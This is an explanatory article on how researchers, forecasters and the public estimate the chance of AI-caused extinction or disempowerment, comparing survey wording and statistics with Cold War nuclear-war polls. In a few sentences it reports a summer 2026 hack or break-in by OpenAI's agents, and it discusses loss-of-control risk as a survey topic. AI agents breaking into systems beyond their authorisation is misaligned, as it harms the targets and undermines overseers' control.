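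Thousands of AI researchers have answered such questions, and they gave lower numbers than the public. In October 2023, 655 researchers gave a median chance of 5 percent that AI would cause human extinction, or something about as bad, within 100 years. A few months earlier, Rethink Priorities had found that Americans gave a median chance of 15 percent for extinction by 2100. The researchers' question covered a longer period and more outcomes, so their numbers should have been higher than the public's if the two groups had agreed.

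### The AI Impacts surveys

The researchers' figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that for the 2023 survey, the group emailed 20,066 people who had published the year before at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It offered them $50 and kept the invitation vague, so that people with strong views on the dangers wouldn't be especially likely to accept. It got 2,778 responses, 15 percent of the people whose addresses worked. The 2022 survey covered only two of the conferences and got 738 responses.

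AI Impacts asked every participant to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each participant also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The three questions differed in the cause or the time limit.

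| What researchers gave a probability for | 2022: mean (median) | 2023: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from future AI advances | 15.7% (5%) | 16.2% (5%) |
| The same, from human inability to control advanced AI | 20.5% (10%) | 19.4% (10%) |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | 14.4% (5%) |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 14% (5%) | 9% (5%) |

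These figures cover "severe disempowerment" as well as extinction, so they include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their fate. News reports often describe them simply as the chance of extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She thinks extinction may be a small part, because some researchers wrote in other disasters and those she has talked to often worry more about something other than extinction.

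AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, a rate of 10 percent. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. The mean answer to the question about future AI advances was 18.3 percent, and the median had risen from 5 to 10 percent.

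The results came out amid the warnings of September 2026, but respondents had answered 21 months earlier, so their answers can't reflect the hack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026.

### Why the mean is so far above the median

In an invented example, ten researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 75 percent. The median, or middle value, is 5 percent. The mean is 16.1 percent, and nearly half of that comes from the single answer of 75. Because nobody can answer below zero, no answer can be far enough below the median to balance the 75.

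Real answers were spread out similarly. In 2023 the median answer on future AI advances was 5 percent, and the middle half of answers spanned 19 points. The lowest answer in the most worried quarter must therefore have been between 19 and 24 percent. The public's answers to Rethink Priorities were similarly lopsided.

AI researchers' mean estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 16 percent, a figure that gives a lot of weight to the most alarmed of them. The median was 5 percent, but a headline with only that number would leave out the quarter who put the chance at around one in five or more.

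Researchers became only slightly more worried in 2024, although the median doubled. People like round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5 or 10 percent, and the median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their minds. Across all three direct questions, about 47 percent of researchers gave a chance of at least 10 percent in 2023, and 51 percent did in 2024. The mean across the three rose by less than two percentage points.

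### Wording effects among researchers

Researchers' answers depended on the wording, and in one case they seem to have committed the conjunction fallacy that YouGov found in the public's answers about nuclear weapons. Those asked about a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI gave a mean probability of 19.4 percent, while those asked about one caused by future AI advances in general gave 16.2 percent. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and with samples this large the gap is unlikely to be chance. The 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction.

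The mean answer to the question about the long run was also odd, at only 9 percent for an "extremely bad" outcome. That category ought to include extinction, and the question told people to assume that very powerful AI would exist, both of which should have raised the answers. Having to divide 100 percent among five outcomes probably lowered them, because it reminded people of less terrible possibilities.

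Both the public and researchers may also give much higher probabilities than they would if the question were asked in another format. AI Impacts discusses an experiment in which college graduates first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated the chance of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than answers to the usual question.

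Grace doubts that AI researchers who say 5 percent actually believe the chance is tiny. She argues that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to type a whole number should type 0 or 1. She also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest. Both arguments are reasonable, though the best test would be to give AI researchers the lightning example too.

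Surveys with different definitions of disaster are even harder to compare. In a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, cited by *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 36 percent agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, and counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. The experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. A single bad hurricane can cause a loss that large, so this result is not necessarily more alarming than the estimate of 5 percent within a century.

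### A century, a decade or no time limit

The time limit made little difference to researchers' answers. Those asked about the next 100 years gave a mean of 14.4 percent, against 16.2 percent for those given no limit, and the medians were the same. These answers may be consistent, since researchers in 2023 gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, so most of the danger they had in mind probably fell within the century. But the answers would also be similar if researchers had ignored the time limit. A question about a shorter period, such as ten years, would have helped to separate the two explanations, but AI Impacts didn't ask one.

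On other questions, the way researchers were asked about time changed their answers a great deal. AI Impacts asked half of them how likely it was that machines would be able to do every task better than people by certain dates, and asked the other half when this would reach certain probabilities. The first group put an even chance 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date for an even chance from 2047 to 2116, though a machine that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job.

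Individual researchers' estimates cover different periods, and some are reported without one. Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10 percent was for the next decade, but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which would end in about four years. SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50 percent and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind at 10 percent or more, with no time limit for either.

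### Did researchers change their minds?

In 2022, researchers estimated that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In 2023, after ChatGPT came out, their estimate was 2047. Portfolio reports that by December 2024 it had moved to 2042.

In surveys by AI Impacts, the mean probability that researchers gave to extinction from future AI advances was 15.7 percent in 2022 and 16.2 percent in 2023. The mean for an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of researchers who gave it a chance of at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. This fall is the better measured of the two results, because 559 people answered the "extremely bad" question in 2022 and only 149 answered the one on future AI advances. AI Impacts also invited more kinds of researchers in 2023, but those from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as the rest.

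In a year when AI's dangers were constantly in the news, researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner but didn't become clearly more afraid of it. The public's concern about AI extinction didn't rise that year either.

AI researchers' views on policy may have changed since 2023. That year, 35 percent said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent preferred faster progress. In December 2024 both shares were 34 percent, though the share who wanted much slower progress had risen from 5 to 9 percent. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems.

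The surveys may disagree partly because their questions covered different things. Someone can want companies to slow down at the frontier and still want faster progress in AI generally. The events of summer 2026 may therefore not explain all of that increase.

### Specialists and superforecasters

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and 88 superforecasters answered the same questions about threats to humanity. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in scored tournaments. They were much less worried about AI than the specialists were. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives each group's median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100.

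| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI specialists | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk specialists | 2% | 1–4.03% |
| General existential-risk specialists | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI specialists' median estimate is about eight times the superforecasters'. There were only 59 AI, nuclear and biological specialists in total, so the true ratio could be much larger or smaller. The sample is also too small to show whether AI specialists were more pessimistic than the nuclear and biological ones.

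Most of the nuclear and biological specialists presumably had no AI career to promote, yet their median estimate was five times the superforecasters'. That counts against the idea that only people in the AI business take extinction seriously. Perhaps people whose careers focus on one possible catastrophe find others easier to believe in.

Superforecasters have shown that they can predict events a few months or years away, but that doesn't prove they can predict events at the end of the century. Specialists know more about the technology but haven't shown that they can predict how it will develop. By the time the tournament's forecasts for 2100 can be checked, it will be too old for anyone to learn much from it.

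More recent results make one possible explanation for the superforecasters' low numbers, that they expected AI to improve slowly, less convincing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts, superforecasters and the public predicted when an AI model would succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster gave an even chance that this would happen by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. These weren't necessarily the same people as in 2022, and being good at programming doesn't make an AI system dangerous.

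In late spring 2026, the institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10 percent of the world's population. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr called the institute's work the best available attempt to forecast such things. The article said AI would "probably not" kill everyone, but that the odds were disturbingly high.

### Do the people who build AI know best?

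AI researchers know how AI systems work and have watched them improve, so they should be better than most people at judging what future systems could do. Critics reply that researchers are not a neutral group, because someone who thought AI would never achieve much would probably have chosen another career. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

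Optimism about AI progress could lead a researcher to expect wonderful results, terrible ones or both, since either would require very powerful AI. In 2023, 64 percent of researchers surveyed gave some chance to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one.

Another worry is that people who are afraid of AI were more likely to fill in the survey. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question to people at a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event began, their mean answer was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' 16.2 percent. Some of that gap is due to the later date and to differences in the question and the people, but people who attend a talk on AI risk are not a representative sample.

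Grace makes a fairly strong case that this didn't happen on a large scale in her survey. About 95 percent of the people who answered any question reached the end, so hardly anyone can have quit in annoyance when extinction came up. Only 10.3 percent said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The best evidence is that the median for extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5 percent among people who had thought about those impacts little or very little, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. They can't have signed up because they were obsessed with the risk.

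This doesn't answer critics who say that AI researchers as a whole are self-selected. A researcher who has never thought about the social impacts of superhuman machines may have gone into AI because of high hopes for it, and no survey of AI researchers can include people who stayed out of the field.

Other surveys don't settle how much non-response matters. In 2019, a different team asked AI researchers about the same five long-run outcomes, and 20 percent of those invited took part. Respondents gave a median probability of 2 percent to an "extremely bad" outcome, compared with 5 percent in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2019 survey may have attracted fewer worried researchers, or researchers may have been less worried that year.

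Among the groups that AI Impacts could check, differences in response rates distorted the results only slightly, and not always in the same direction. Women responded less often than men and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often, and they gave higher chances of extinction or disempowerment.

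About nine in ten of the people invited in December 2024 never replied, and their views are unknown. The survey's firmest result is therefore that around 760 published AI researchers put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10 percent or more. That is under 4 percent of the addresses AI Impacts emailed, too few to prove that half of the profession thinks so, but enough to disprove the claim that only a few eccentrics are worried. Grace gives disproving that claim as one of her main reasons for running the survey.

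The AI Impacts surveys probably underrepresent the people building the most advanced systems, because AI Impacts finds participants through their publications and the leading companies publish less than they used to. Other sources on these people are much more selective. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed 22 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had released 12 when SMARTmania wrote about them. Palisade admits that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that the series includes too many members of safety teams.

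Company staff also have reasons to overstate or understate the risk. Talk of extinction could advertise how powerful a product is, and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her salary. But someone who thought their employer's work might kill everyone would have a reason to play down the danger, if only to feel better about their job. Nanda said he would quit if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. If people who lose that belief leave, a survey of current staff would miss some of the most pessimistic.

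Knowing AI well may not be enough to judge the risk of extinction, because many extinction scenarios depend on biology. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI system could easily make a virus capable of wiping out humanity. He argues that the steps have to happen in the right order and under the right conditions, and that if designing such a virus were simple, designing drugs would be too. Nuclear specialists would have had a similar problem in 1982, since a physicist who designed warheads knew what they would do to a city but not whether a president would ever order their use.

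Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be open to proof or disproof, and that predictions of extinction aren't. This is less true of a forecast with a date, since "within ten years" can turn out to be wrong. But a researcher who says 5 percent has allowed for both outcomes, so if humanity is still here in 2123, nobody will be able to say whether 5 percent was too high.

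## Forecast or expression of worry

When someone tells a pollster that AI will probably end humanity, or that a nuclear war is likely within ten years, nobody checks later whether they were right. The respondent may be giving an estimate of the chances. Or they may be frightened, or think that the world is going wrong, and choose "likely" because it is the available answer closest to what they feel or think.

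If answers report beliefs, they should change in response to news about the danger, and more people should expect a catastrophe when the question covers a longer period. A person's answer about AI should also do little to predict their answer about asteroids. If answers express a feeling, gloomy people should give gloomy answers about everything, and the length of the period should hardly matter. Few pollsters have tried to distinguish the two, but there is some evidence from both eras.

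### War and depression at once

In the late 1940s the survey researcher Paul Sheatsley noticed that many Americans expected both a third world war and a major depression within two years. The two predictions were hard to reconcile, since World War II had ended the Great Depression by putting nearly everyone to work. Sheatsley concluded that some people "just naturally expect the occurrence of unhappy events".

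Mueller looked for the same tendency in hundreds of tables that compared answers to the war question with other answers from the same polls. People who expected war soon also tended to expect a faltering economy, the failure of the Korean peace talks and a less compromising Russia. A reasonable person could connect the last two with war, since failed talks make war more likely. The link with the economy is harder to explain that way, and general pessimism seems the most obvious explanation.

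Mueller's best evidence comes from questions on which people's politics and temperament would lead to opposite answers. In every such case he found, the answers matched people's optimism rather than their politics. People who didn't expect war tended to be doves and disapproved of American toughness towards Russia, but they tended to say that this toughness would help the cause of peace, as an optimist would. They also wanted an international agreement to restrict the hydrogen bomb, yet tended to think that its existence made war less likely.

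General pessimism helps to explain who expected a war, but not when expectations rose, because expectations followed international tension rather than the economy. A pessimist can start out rating war as more likely than an optimist does and still raise that rating after bad news from Korea.

Any single poll result therefore partly reflects general pessimism. Mueller's summary doesn't include the strength of the relationship, so we can't subtract that part. When pollsters repeat a question, most of the effect should cancel out in the comparison, unless the public has become more pessimistic in general between polls.

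### Nine ways for humanity to end

YouGov's second poll of April 2023 allows a similar check for AI, because it asked the same people about nine possible causes of human extinction. YouGov's report gives exact likelihood figures for only six. AI ranked seventh by likelihood, so the three causes without exact figures must have scored at least as high as AI.

| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned | At least somewhat likely |
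|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| A pandemic | 53% | 44% or more |
| Climate change | 52% | 44% or more |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| An act of God | 42% | 62% |
| An asteroid impact | 37% | 44% or more |
| A global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| An alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

Four causes worried more people than AI did. The 46 percent who were concerned about AI is still a lot of people, but 37 percent were concerned about asteroids and a quarter about aliens, which makes the result look less like a special fear of AI.

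Respondents who were concerned about one threat also tended to be concerned about the others. If the concerns had been unrelated, the share of respondents concerned about all nine would be the nine percentages multiplied together, which is less than 1 in 1,000, and about 0.3 percent would have been concerned about none. The actual shares were 1 in 10 and 17 percent. More than a fifth of the people who were concerned about AI must also have been concerned about everything else on the list, including aliens.

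Some of this overlap is sensible. A world war would probably involve nuclear weapons, and someone who thinks governments handle emergencies badly has a reason to worry about pandemics, climate change and AI together. Other respondents may have given the same answer to every item on the list out of habit, which would reflect neither pessimism nor a belief about how likely each event was.

The list also casts doubt on the idea that young adults were more worried about AI in 2023 because they were more familiar with it. YouGov found age gaps about as large for asteroids, aliens, acts of God, climate change and a global inability to have children, which familiarity with AI would not explain. Much of the age gap on AI probably reflected a wider difference between age groups in how readily they express concern about unusual catastrophes.

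General pessimism probably doesn't explain all of young people's fear of AI. In August 2025, YouGov limited people to three likely causes of extinction, so a pessimist had no more choices than anyone else, and the young were still more likely than the old to choose AI.

### Judging a danger by how it feels

A feeling can also produce a sincere belief. Psychologists use the word *affect* for a quick sense that something is good or bad. According to Paul Slovic and his colleagues, people often rely on that sense to judge an unfamiliar risk, and they judge the risk to be high if the feeling is bad. In one experiment, people who read that nuclear power had large benefits tended to rate its risks lower, although they had read nothing about the risks. They believed their estimates, even though the estimates came partly from how they felt.

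If Americans judged AI this way, the people who like it least should expect the worst from it. The polls only partly support this. Complaints of all kinds about AI rose in spring 2025, as this would predict. But women dislike AI more than men do and are no more likely to expect it to cause extinction, and frequent users are more concerned about extinction than other people are. Perhaps people's answers depend on dread of the catastrophe itself, which those who enjoy using a chatbot can also feel.

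In the nuclear surveys, how much people worried about war often did not match how likely they thought it was. Fiske describes preliminary research that sorted people by their attitude to the threat. "Hedonists", who thought the possibility of nuclear war justified enjoying life now, considered war highly probable but reported only moderate worry. "Altruistic fatalists" thought war quite possible but felt little anxiety about it, while "disarmists" worried most. The first two groups' answers are hard to explain if calling a nuclear war likely was just another way of saying "I'm worried".

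Worry about nuclear war was also correlated with a general fear of death, low self-esteem and a sense of being vulnerable. None of these would help anyone predict what Moscow would do. The influence could have run the other way, since thinking about nuclear war might make a person feel vulnerable. Either way, answers to a question about concern partly reflect the respondent's psychology.

A questionnaire can also bring a feeling to mind. *Survey instructions bias perceptions of environmental health risks* (2024) tested this on a nationally representative sample of 800 people. Before rating several hazards, some read instructions that drew attention to electromagnetic fields, some read about carbon monoxide, and the rest read only that the study was about environmental health risks. Drawing attention to one hazard biased the ratings. This bias may be small for AI extinction, since YouGov got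 the same result in 2023 with and without the pause letter's warning. However, the two polls also differed in other ways.

### When 50 percent means "I don't know"

Asking for a number may not separate what people believe from what they feel. When surveys leave a blank for a probability, suspiciously many people write 50, even for unlikely events such as dying from breast cancer. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found that this excess of 50s disappeared when respondents got a scale with the possible answers marked on it. They concluded that some people write 50 because they are thinking "fifty-fifty", meaning they have no idea.

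Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to estimate their chance of living or dying in the next ten years, then asked what they meant by their answer. People who answered 50% were more likely than others to explain that they had no idea or that nobody could know.

A few such answers can change an average a great deal. Suppose 30 percent of respondents have no opinion about AI extinction and write 50, while the other 70 percent write 5:

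0.30 × 50 + 0.70 × 5 = 15 + 3.5 = 18.5

The mean is 18.5 percent, so a headline could report that the public puts the chance of extinction at nearly one in five, even though everyone with an opinion puts it at one in twenty. The median in this example is still 5 percent, but people with no opinion would change it if they made up more than half of the sample.

Printing a scale removes the bump at 50 but doesn't solve this problem. *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) suggests that people who would have written 50 because they had no opinion pick numbers from all over the scale instead. If their answers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, they still average 50, so the overall mean in the example is still inflated at 18.5, even though the distribution looks more believable.

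The answers in real surveys on extinction are lopsided in the same way. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes several surveys from 2017 in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction within 50 years was 1 percent or less, while the means were between 11 and 18 percent. Between 11 and 18 percent of respondents answered 50 or higher, which added at least 5.5 to 9 points to the mean. Some of them may have thought extinction that likely, but their answers look the same as those of people who had no idea.

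However, people with no opinion can't fully explain the high numbers for AI. Rethink Priorities found a median of 15 percent for extinction by 2100, so at least half the sample answered 15 or more. If 30 percent of the sample answered 50 because they had no opinion, at least another 20 percent must have answered 15 or more for some other reason.

The nuclear survey with an average closest to 50 is harder to interpret. Lytle and Karl (2020), in *Understanding Americans’ Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior*, surveyed 2,050 Americans online in spring 2018 and another 1,479 that summer. They asked respondents how likely they were to be "affected by a nuclear attack in your lifetime". The averages were 43.7 and 44.2 percent, the medians were 48 and 49, and the most common answer in both surveys was 50. An attack on Seoul could also affect an American, so these figures don't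 measure the perceived chance of a nuclear explosion on American soil.

Respondents answered on a slider where 50 was labeled "equally likely as unlikely", a natural choice for someone with no idea. If 30 percent of the first sample had no opinion and averaged 50, the others averaged 41, so removing those with no opinion would change the average little. For the others to average only 5, 86 percent of the sample would have to have no opinion. That share seems implausibly high, though Lytle and Karl also found that most people don't think about the possibility of a nuclear attack.

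Some of the answers do look like judgements about risk. City dwellers gave estimates 5 to 7 points higher than other people, and cities are more likely targets. Older people gave lower estimates, which makes sense because the question covered the rest of their lives, but the drop was too small. Lytle and Karl's statistical model predicts an answer of 50 for an 18-year-old and 33 for an 80-year-old. If both saw the same danger in every year ahead, the 80-year-old, with perhaps nine years left to live, should have said about 10.

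People who got news from more sources on more days gave higher estimates, while those who said they followed current events closely gave slightly lower ones. Heavy news exposure may frighten people without telling them much, although frightened people may also watch more news. The average estimate didn't change between the two surveys, even though President Trump met North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, in June. One friendly meeting may not have been enough, since Americans in Mueller's data also took months to trust Soviet gestures.

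### When stated probabilities are informative

People can state useful probabilities about their own lives, according to the evidence reviewed in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018). Older Americans' estimates of their chances of survival were close to official life tables on average and helped predict who would live. Teenagers' estimates of their chance of finishing high school predicted whether they did. Girls' estimates of their chance of having chlamydia predicted their test results, even after accounting for the risk factors they reported.

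In all these cases the respondents knew things about themselves that the researchers didn't, but nobody has such private knowledge about human extinction. The studies show that ordinary people can express what they know as a probability, but that is no reason to trust the numbers people give when they know very little.

Bruine de Bruin and Carman also randomly gave 5,366 Dutch adults either a blank to fill in or one of two visual scales, and asked half of them what they had meant by some of their answers. The scales reduced the number of people answering 0, 50 or 100, especially among those who were bad with numbers. Answers on the scales predicted health behaviour and outcomes at least as well as answers in the blank. A pollster asking about AI could copy this experiment and use the follow-up question to report how many people thought their number was a good estimate.

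The best evidence that people were reporting beliefs about nuclear war, rather than expressing worry, comes from events that made them think about it more without making them expect it more, such as the Cuban missile crisis and *The Day After*. The jump in November 1950 fits either reading, because China's attack was both frightening and informative.

In both eras, more people also expected the catastrophe when the question covered a longer period, and fear alone wouldn't produce that pattern.

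But people don't seem to have precise numbers in mind for AI extinction, since their estimates fell sharply when researchers asked for them in the form "1 in X". Many people probably believe something vague, such as "unlikely but possible", and turn it into whatever sort of number seems to fit the question.

### Paying for accuracy and asking for reasons

Paying people for correct predictions is a common way to get them to say what they really believe, but it can't work for extinction, because no one who predicted it correctly would be alive to be paid. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments have a related problem, because scores for long-range forecasts arrive too slowly to be useful and it's hard to find short-range events that could stand in for the distant outcome.

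The 2022 tournament on existential risk therefore also rewarded specialists and superforecasters for sharing their best arguments, and asked them to explain their probabilities. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither group had moved the other much. If the two groups disagreed only because they had seen different evidence, sharing it should have brought them closer.

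Temperament could be part of the reason, but the participants may also have known the opposing arguments before they started, or disagreed about how far to trust any argument about something that has never happened. They had spent months giving reasons for their forecasts, so it would be unfair to call those forecasts expressions of worry. Most people who answer an ordinary poll take a few seconds and never have to give a reason, so mood can affect their answers more.

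### What each kind of question measures

A question about concern measures feeling, as intended. The 46 percent who were concerned in 2023 about AI ending humanity weren't making a forecast. Many of them were also concerned about most other catastrophes, so the figure is best compared with those for other dangers in the same poll.

Questions that ask whether people expect an event within a set time come closest to forecasts. During the Cold War, changes in the answers followed the danger of war fairly well, although general pessimism makes the level at any one time unreliable. A statement without a time limit, such as "AI will destroy humanity", gives respondents less to forecast, and they can agree with it simply because they think things are heading in a bad direction.

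Stated probabilities contain more information than either, but only for people who have an opinion. A pollster who publishes only the mean hides the difference between a public that thinks extinction fairly likely and one in which most people think it very unlikely and the rest have no idea. Publishing the median and the share who answered exactly 50 helps show that difference.

The evidence that people's answers about war were partly forecasts comes from questions about whether they expected war within a set period, which pollsters repeated during crises. This evidence doesn't apply to most of the well-known AI polls, which ask about concern or set no time limit. The evidence on general pessimism does apply, because answers to YouGov's list of nine threats show much the same pattern that Sheatsley noticed in the 1940s. Pollsters could test whether answers about AI are also partly forecasts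 by asking whether AI is likely to cause human extinction within ten years, then repeating the question in the same words after the next serious incident.

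## High expectation, low priority

In 1986, 49 percent of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 percent or more, according to the Gallup figures in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*. But when Gallup asked that January about the nation's most pressing problem, only 11 percent named nuclear war or the arms race. If opinion was the same in both surveys, more than three quarters of those who saw at least an even chance of world war named something else. The gap is wider in the AI polls of 2026.

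### What people named instead

The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) gives the other answers from January. Thirty percent named international tensions of some kind, up from 20 percent the previous October. That included the 11 percent for nuclear war, 6 percent for terrorism and 5 percent for the Middle East. Eighteen percent named unemployment or the fear of a recession, and 11 percent named the budget deficit, the same share as nuclear war.

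These answers are not necessarily contradictory. A person can expect a war within ten years and still be more bothered by losing a job this month. The question is also about the nation, which may steer people towards domestic problems, and respondents have to think of an answer unprompted.

Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick (1986), in *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions*, tested whether the way the question was asked kept people from mentioning their fear of nuclear war. Changing the form of the question changed the answers, and so did asking about the world instead of the nation, but neither change explained why so few people brought up nuclear war. The most likely remaining explanation is low salience, meaning that most people weren't thinking about nuclear war until someone asked.

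The question can certainly pick up nuclear fear when people are preoccupied with it, as Boyer's figure of 64 percent for 1959 shows.

### Why most people did nothing

Fiske compares the average American to a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend was afraid when asked, but she rarely thought about it and lived normally. Fiske got similar odds of dying in a nuclear war by combining the one-in-three lifetime chance of war from the Pittsburgh survey with people's doubts that they would survive one. About 70 percent of Americans rated their chances of surviving as poor, up from about 40 percent in the 1950s.

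Comparing people's calm about nuclear war with a cancer patient's makes it look stranger than it was, because the danger of war was spread over a lifetime, while a cancer patient usually faces most of the danger in the next few years.

People's behaviour still puzzled many observers. Seventy-seven percent supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, yet most didn't write to newspapers or Congress, sign petitions, or join or give money to antinuclear groups. Even after *The Day After* aired, the people who contacted such groups mostly wanted information.

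Fiske explains the inaction in terms of salience and political efficacy, which is the sense that one's own political action can make a difference. She compares ordinary people with antinuclear activists and with survivalists, who prepare to live through a war.

| | Thinks about nuclear war | Can citizens prevent it? | Could they survive it? | Typical action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | Seldom | No | No | None |
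| Antinuclear activists | Several minutes a day | Yes | No | Letters, donations |
| Survivalists | Often | No | Yes | Shelters, stored food |

Activists' opinions were only somewhat stronger than everyone else's. They stood out more for thinking about nuclear war often and in concrete detail, believing that citizens working together could influence the government, and having friends and family who supported what they did. Survivalists considered nuclear war fairly likely but didn't report being worried about it, perhaps because they thought they could live through it. So whether someone has stocked a shelter isn't a reliable sign of how afraid they are.

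Fiske didn't think ordinary people were irrational. Someone who expects to die in a nuclear war has no practical reason to protest if one person's protest makes no difference. She expected many of her readers to find this intolerable when everyone's life was at stake. She replied that the size of a disaster doesn't show whether a particular person can prevent it, and that informed people disagreed about whether citizens' action helped at all.

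Her defence is fairly convincing, partly because most people do little about any political issue besides vote. Their inaction on nuclear war is therefore weak evidence of whether their fear was sincere. She also warned researchers who worried about nuclear war not to assume that everyone else secretly felt the same urgency.

### AI among voters' top issues

The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain reports that 27 percent said human extinction because of AI was likely. Only 6 percent listed AI as one of their top two issues, and 25 percent of all respondents thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

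Voters who thought AI was likely to end humanity were apparently hardly more inclined than other voters to treat it as a top issue. If 27 percent thought extinction likely and 25 percent thought so without ranking AI, about 2 percent did both, which is around 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely. The remaining 4 percent who ranked AI came from the other 73 percent of voters, and make up 5 or 6 percent of them. Rounding could hide a difference of several points, but even then about nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely cared more about two other issues.

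Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI's effects in their own lives. Jain compares this to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but they gave little sign beforehand of how badly doing so would hurt Republicans. Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority.

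The summer of 2026 was a partial test of this. Gallup still asks Americans an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). The category closest to AI in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* is "Advancement of computers/technology". Fewer than 0.5 percent of Americans gave an answer in that category in May, June or July. After July's news of the break-in by OpenAI's agents, 1 percent did in each month from August to October.

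With numbers this small, the increase could be from 0.4 to 0.6 percent. Gallup may also have counted some worries about AI under other categories, such as unemployment if the respondent talked about jobs. But even a generous correction would leave AI far below the 11 percent for nuclear war in 1986. The break-in was a real event, but it affected few people's lives, so it doesn't refute Jain's explanation.

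Priority questions that name AI give much higher figures. In an October 8–12 survey of 1,119 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 35 percent said AI was among the most important issues for their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The figure was 85 percent for the economy, 84 for the cost of living, 69 for health care and 64 for the war with Iran. These shares add up to far more than 100 percent, so respondents could choose several issues.

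| Poll | What people had to do | Nuclear war or AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, January 1986 | Name the most pressing national problem | Nuclear war and the arms race | 11% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Give two top issues | AI | 6% |
| Gallup, October 2026 | Name the most important problem | Computers and technology | 1% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Say which issues mattered most to their vote | AI | 35% |
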